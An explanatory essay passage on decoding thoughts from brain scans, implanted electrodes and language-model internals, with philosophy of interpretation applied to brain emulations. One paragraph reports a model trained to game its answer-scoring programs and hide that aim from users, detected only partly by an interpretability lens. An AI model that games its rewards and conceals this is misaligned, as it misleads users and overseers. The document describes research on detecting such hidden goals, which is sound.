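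Suppose two neurons produce 10 and 2 spikes when someone sees a dog, and 3 and 9 when they see a car. A simple decoder subtracts the second count from the first and outputs "dog" if the result is positive. A new picture that produces 8 and 4 spikes gives a result of 4, so the decoder outputs "dog". It does this even if the picture shows a horse, because its builders gave it only two possible answers. Modern decoders have many more, but it is still important to ask which parts of an answer came from the brain.

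### Describing what someone sees or recalls

In *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025), the decoder produces whole sentences. Six people each spent about 17 hours on the experiments in an MRI scanner, including nearly 12 hours watching more than 2,000 short, silent videos to train the decoder. Other people had written 20 captions for each video. The method has four steps:

1. A language model converts the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
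2. A linear rule, which just adds up weighted brain signals, learns to predict these numbers from the scans.
3. When the person watches a new video, the rule predicts a list of numbers for it.
4. A second language model starts from a meaningless placeholder and suggests changes of wording. Software keeps the versions whose numbers best match the predicted ones, and repeats this 100 times.

Horikawa tested the sentences by using them to identify the right video among 100 candidates. This worked about half the time for every participant, compared with 1% for guessing. When participants closed their eyes and recalled the videos, the same decoder's accuracy was nearly 40% for the best participant.

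The result for recall is especially useful because the decoder had been trained only on what people saw. Nobody has labelled examples of a person's private memories, but people inspecting an emulation could train a decoder on what the emulation sees and then ask the emulation to recall its childhood. It would have to be recalling a memory for the decoder to read it, because a memory that isn't being recalled is probably stored in the synapses, as in preserved tissue, and not in current activity. Decoding childhood memories would be harder than decoding recall in this experiment, though. The participants had practised recalling these particular videos and read a description of each just before recalling it, and the main scores used averages of five attempts. Decoding was less accurate while they read the description than while they recalled the video, which suggests that decoding during recall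 relied mainly on their mental images.

The language models supply the English, since all six participants were native Japanese speakers. They may also supply some of the content. Horikawa tested this by shuffling the words of the finished sentences, which made them match the brain data less well. A decoder trained on shuffled captions also produced jumbled sentences, so the second language model doesn't impose a sensible order on its input. But the videos mostly showed ordinary scenes, and nobody has tested whether the decoder would correctly describe a man biting a dog or change it to a dog biting a man. Horikawa calls the method an interpretation of mental content, not a literal reconstruction.

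*High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) describes a model that does the reverse of decoding. It takes any sentence and predicts the brain activity that a matching picture would produce. Such a model could be used to check a decoder, because if the decoder's sentence is right, the activity predicted from it should resemble the recorded activity.

### Listening to inner speech

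Each point in Horikawa's scans covers more than half a million neurons, at the brain's average density. Implanted electrodes record from much smaller groups. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people with electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. They had lost most or all of their speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. When one woman imagined saying one of seven words, a simple decoder identified it 73% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing and 98% when she tried to say it aloud.

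Three participants also imagined whole sentences, which a computer decoded in real time. The researchers trained it on up to an hour of imagined sentences, plus earlier recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rate was between 14% and 33%. For the two participants who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it was between 26% and 54%. A language model helped by favouring likely sequences of words.

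The researchers then looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial. The decoder could output only numbers, so it would have produced them whatever the participants were thinking. But it decoded each number separately, with no bias towards rising sequences, so the rise is good evidence that it was detecting the counting.

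It did much worse with free thought. When participants thought about things like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish these phrases because they couldn't tell whether they matched what participants had been thinking.

### A machine whose every number we know

Large language models show what researchers can do with complete access to a complicated system. Whether or not these models have minds, engineers can read and change every number in them. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in a series of layers. The last layer converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next. The vectors in the middle layers have no labels to show what they represent.

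Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, label them by working out what they dispose the model to say, either immediately or later. They call their method the Jacobian lens:

1. Choose a middle layer and calculate how a tiny change in its vector would affect the last layer's vectors, for the same token and later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
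2. Do this throughout 1,000 texts and average the results.
3. Multiply the vector by the averaged table, then apply the model's own final step for turning vectors into scores.
4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, if h(t) is the middle-layer vector for token *t*:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t
scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h(t)))

*W* is the model's table for converting vectors into token scores, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

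Averaging separates the words that a state generally makes the model more likely to output from those it makes more likely in just one text. Suppose a small change raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every text, and that of "eight" by 6 in a single text about legs. Over 1,000 texts, the average increases are 2 for "spider" and 0.006 for "eight", so the lens labels the change "spider".

The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic. They gave it the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it correctly predicted "8". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They then measured how strongly the vector pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions. When they swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else, the model's answer changed to "6".

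In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swapping the hidden concept for another changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, so several parts of the model seem to use the same state. But in a wider test that included months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked. Most of the failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present.

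### What the lens misses

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model reported that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

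The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. It can break lines of text at the right width, which requires tracking their length, yet no numbers appear in the lens while it does this. They do appear when someone asks how long a line is. So a blank reading is weak evidence that a belief or plan is absent, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit might become so automatic that the lens no longer shows it.

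The lens is also limited to concepts that have a single token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Some of its lists make no sense. It gives words without their relations, so a reader who saw "man", "dog" and "bite" would have to guess who bit whom. Methods that describe a vector in full sentences can express relations, but they take more compute and may include details that aren't in the vector. A linear probe is a simpler method that looks for one concept researchers choose in advance, but it may find information that the model never uses.

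### Three tests of a reading

A good reading should predict new cases. Horikawa's decoder does this for videos it wasn't trained on, so its labels can't be made up like the ones Putnam used for his rock. But accurate prediction doesn't show that a reading has found the cause. The transistors that responded to brightness might have helped someone predict the screen's brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it.

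A stronger test is to change the state and see whether behaviour changes as the reading predicts. The prediction has to be specific, because removing a "Donkey Kong transistor" stops Donkey Kong even though the label is false. The spider experiment is more convincing because a damaged model could give many wrong answers other than 6. The researchers also checked whether the "spider" direction worked by containing a little of the answer "8". Swapping hidden concepts took effect in earlier layers than swapping answers did, so the model seems to use the concept before working out the answer.

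Even a successful swap shows only that the state plays the expected role inside the machine. To check whether a reading is true, we need to compare it with a record that doesn't depend on the decoder. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that other researchers had trained to get high marks from the programs that score its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had also been trained to hide this aim from users. The lens showed "reward" or "bias" among its top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a version without the hidden aim. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. Both were mixed in with ordinary ones like "chat" and "assistant", and someone who didn't suspect the model might have overlooked them.

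### Could two different readings both be right?

The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in his 1960 book *Word and Object* that even complete evidence about what people are disposed to say would not settle what they mean. He imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since the two always appear together. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", which might mean "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit all the evidence and still disagree, and that there would be no fact about which was correct.

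The same problem arises for the lens. If we relabel "spider" as "undetached spider parts" and "ant" as "undetached ant parts", the swap experiment gives the same result. Looking at more of the machine's states might favour one reading, but a follower of Quine could relabel those too. In practice, this kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless, because someone who wants to know whether the copy is afraid of spiders can use either reading.

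Other ambiguities matter more. For example, a man may take an umbrella on a rainy day because he wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off, or because he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract rain.

The American philosopher David Lewis took up this problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out what Karl believes, wants and means, which is close to the position of someone inspecting an emulation. Lewis proposed that a correct interpretation must satisfy several constraints, including these:

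- **Charity**: Karl mostly believes and wants what a person with his life history should.
- **Rationalisation**: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness**: when he speaks, he generally tries to say what he believes to be true.

Charity rules out the interpretation that the man wants to get wet, unless something in his past explains why he would. Lewis thought that if two quite different interpretations ever satisfied every constraint perfectly, we must have missed a constraint. He recognised that this was a statement of faith, but it is a reasonable way to proceed. Charity works worst for people with strange beliefs, because it assumes that they think what most people would in their place. Horikawa's decoder might make a similar mistake and turn a man biting a dog into a dog biting a man.

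### What the machine doesn't contain

Lewis's constraints refer to Karl's life history, which isn't all inside his head. Putnam argued in 1975 that what people's words mean also depends partly on things outside their heads. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is some other chemical that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have been in matching states (ignoring the water in their bodies), yet one would have been talking about water and the other about something else. Many philosophers apply this to thoughts as well as words. If they are right, nobody could learn everything about what a copy is thinking from the machine alone.

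Suppose one woman broke a vase when she was six, and another heard her brother tell such a story so often that she came to picture it as her own memory. Their mental images, and the brain states behind them, could in principle be the same, but only the first woman remembers breaking a vase. A decoder might describe the image correctly in both cases, but someone reading its output would still need to know what happened in each woman's childhood to tell which one was remembering. Some philosophers reply that the two women share a narrower kind of content, how the past seems to them, which depends only on what is inside them. A decoder might then be able to read how the past seems to a copied mind, though not whether it happened that way.

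The American philosopher Donald Davidson went further in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical duplicate of him. He held that the duplicate couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it had no thoughts at all. On his view, CerebroSim wouldn't have had a person's memories even if its random wiring had happened to match that person's brain exactly. A copy made from a scan has a better claim to the person's memories, because the person's past caused the copy's states through the scan.

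### Asking the mind

A simpler way to find out what a mind is thinking is to run it and ask. Its answers can't settle whether a copy is conscious, but they might be a good guide to what the copy believes and remembers. Asking could work better than it does with people, because the copy's operators could save its state and restore it before each new question, so that no answer influenced the next.

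The copy might lie or be wrong about its own thinking, and it would misremember things as people do. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's genuine introspection is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that they often make up explanations for the rest. It cites studies of choice blindness. In one well-known version, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Most don't notice, and many explain why they chose the face they are holding.

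Language models make similar mistakes. The commentary cites earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. In the Jacobian lens study, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It had settled on soccer, but after they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in its internal state, it answered "Rugby". So its answer did depend on its internal state, but only on the state when it answered.

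Sometimes the model's answer differs from what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its answer for it with the other choice. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the choice it hadn't preferred, although "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens just after the forced words. The researchers interpret this as a silent objection, and the word was much weaker when the forced choice matched the model's preference. But they don't report changing this state to see what effect it has, so their interpretation is less certain than the one in the spider example.

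Comparing a copy's answers with a decoder's readings would catch some mistakes, as long as the two are reasonably independent. A decoder trained on the copy's own reports would repeat its errors. Training the decoder on things the copy has just seen or heard would be safer. Researchers could then test both on events with a reliable outside record, such as a dated photograph. If the two agree about an event nobody else witnessed, their accuracy on the recorded events gives some reason to believe them.

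A person can refuse to answer a question, but a good decoder could read the answer anyway. Kunz and colleagues tested one protection, a decoder that stays locked until its user silently thinks of a keyword. In tests with one participant, it detected whether she had thought of the keyword with 98.75% accuracy. This works for someone whose decoder has the lock built in, but a mind copied onto a machine would have to rely on whoever runs the machine to install a lock and leave it on.
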